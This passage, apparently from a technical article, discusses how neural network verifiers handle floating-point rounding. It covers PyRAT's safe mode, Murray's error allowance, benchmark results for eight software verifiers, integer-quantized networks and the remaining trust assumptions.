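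Users can turn off PyRAT's safe mode to save time. In Kaulen and colleagues' competition report, the PyRAT team says the tool maintains floating-point soundness, but also that it uses graphics processors for larger ReLU networks. The safe mode isn't available on graphics processors, so the guarantee doesn't cover those runs.

It is hard to tell from published results how much PyRAT's safe mode slows it down. Tsao and Talbot found that PyRAT in safe mode solved one of nine SAT ReLU instances within five minutes, which they attribute to the time spent switching the processor's rounding direction. But they ran the version without safe rounding only on a graphics processor. Running PyRAT on the same processor with the safe mode on and off would measure the slowdown directly. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, ran out of time on the larger instances.

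Safe rounding in the verifier could be combined with Murray's allowance for the network. If the verifier's lower bound on the margin is sound in real arithmetic and larger than A₂, the margin also stays positive in float32. The check wouldn't need A₁, because the verifier's bound doesn't start from a margin that the network computed.

The allowance needn't be much larger for the l∞ regions that most verifiers use. On a 784-pixel image, an l∞ ball of radius 0.1 fits inside an l2 ball of radius 2.8. For an average EMNIST-ByClass image, the maximum input length would rise from 10.6 to about 13.1, so the allowance would grow by roughly a quarter. Murray didn't test this combination, and for a network with large spectral norms the allowance could still be too big to be useful.

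### Modeling every rounded operation

A verifier can also model the network's rounded arithmetic in detail. FMIPVerify does this with mixed-integer programming, using intervals to represent the rounding. Murray notes that its published tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of his.

General-purpose software verifiers can check a network that has been translated into C, including the effects of each rounding. For example, SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, computes x ÷ (1 + |x|) and should never fall as x rises. In float32, though, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003, which a verifier that assumes real arithmetic would miss.

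*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports how eight software verifiers did on 912 tasks with known answers. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task.

| Type of task | Number | Correct answers, average tool | Wrong answers, average tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers, with 2 to 10 values | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
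| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Small networks made for the benchmark | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Control networks from the verification competition | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability networks from the verification competition | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The average tool answered 11% of tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly. Most of the wrong answers were reports of bugs that didn't exist. But PeSCo declared ten faulty SAT ReLU networks safe, which is equivalent to issuing false certificates, so a tool that models floating point in principle can still be unsound if it has bugs.

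Of the tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC solved the most tasks, with 162. In one group of 108 tasks built from 18 small networks, it solved 16, and ten of those 16 involved networks with layers only four neurons wide. The narrowest layers in Murray's networks have 128 neurons. Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no mistakes.

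### Networks that use integers

Some small processors have no floating-point hardware, so developers convert networks to integer or fixed-point arithmetic. A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed scale, such as 314 standing for 3.14. Integer addition is exact unless it overflows, so the order of additions no longer matters. Rounding occurs only where the program rescales a result, and it follows a rule specified in the program.

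Networks quantized to integer arithmetic are easier to model exactly. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, translate such a network into a mixed-integer problem that follows its arithmetic bit by bit. The certificate then covers the integer network's rounding and needs no separate allowance for it. The solver still works in floating point, so its tolerances could cause errors. The developer must also accept any accuracy lost in the conversion, and the certificate does not apply to the original network.

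### What the user still has to trust

Even a proven allowance for rounding depends on assumptions about the machine. Murray's error bound holds for any order of additions, so it avoids the main difficulty that Szász and colleagues raised. It also removes the need to force every machine to add in the same order, which Yao and colleagues say slows computation considerably and takes a lot of engineering effort. However, the computer-checked version of the proof covers only sums added one term after another. For other orders, the bound relies on a standard textbook theorem.

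The bound also assumes that the machine computes the ordinary products and rounds the result of each operation to the nearest floating-point number. It doesn't cover the Winograd method for convolutions, which computes different products, or hardware that silently uses a lower precision. Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Functions such as the sigmoid would need an extra term for the rounding error in computing them.

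Some software replaces extremely small results with zero, as TensorFlow does in float32. Murray ran his networks with other software to avoid this, but he also worked out the larger error allowance that such software would require. For a sum of 784 products, the extra error is at most about 2 × 10^-35, which would add practically nothing to the allowance. The computer-checked proof doesn't include this case yet.

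The last assumption is that the certifier's code is correct. Murray checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has formally verified. He wrote both the proofs and the program with the help of generative AI. Rocq would catch a faulty proof, but nothing comparable checks the program. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the results of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on their three networks, but the part that handles rounding has only been audited by hand and tested against known counterexamples.
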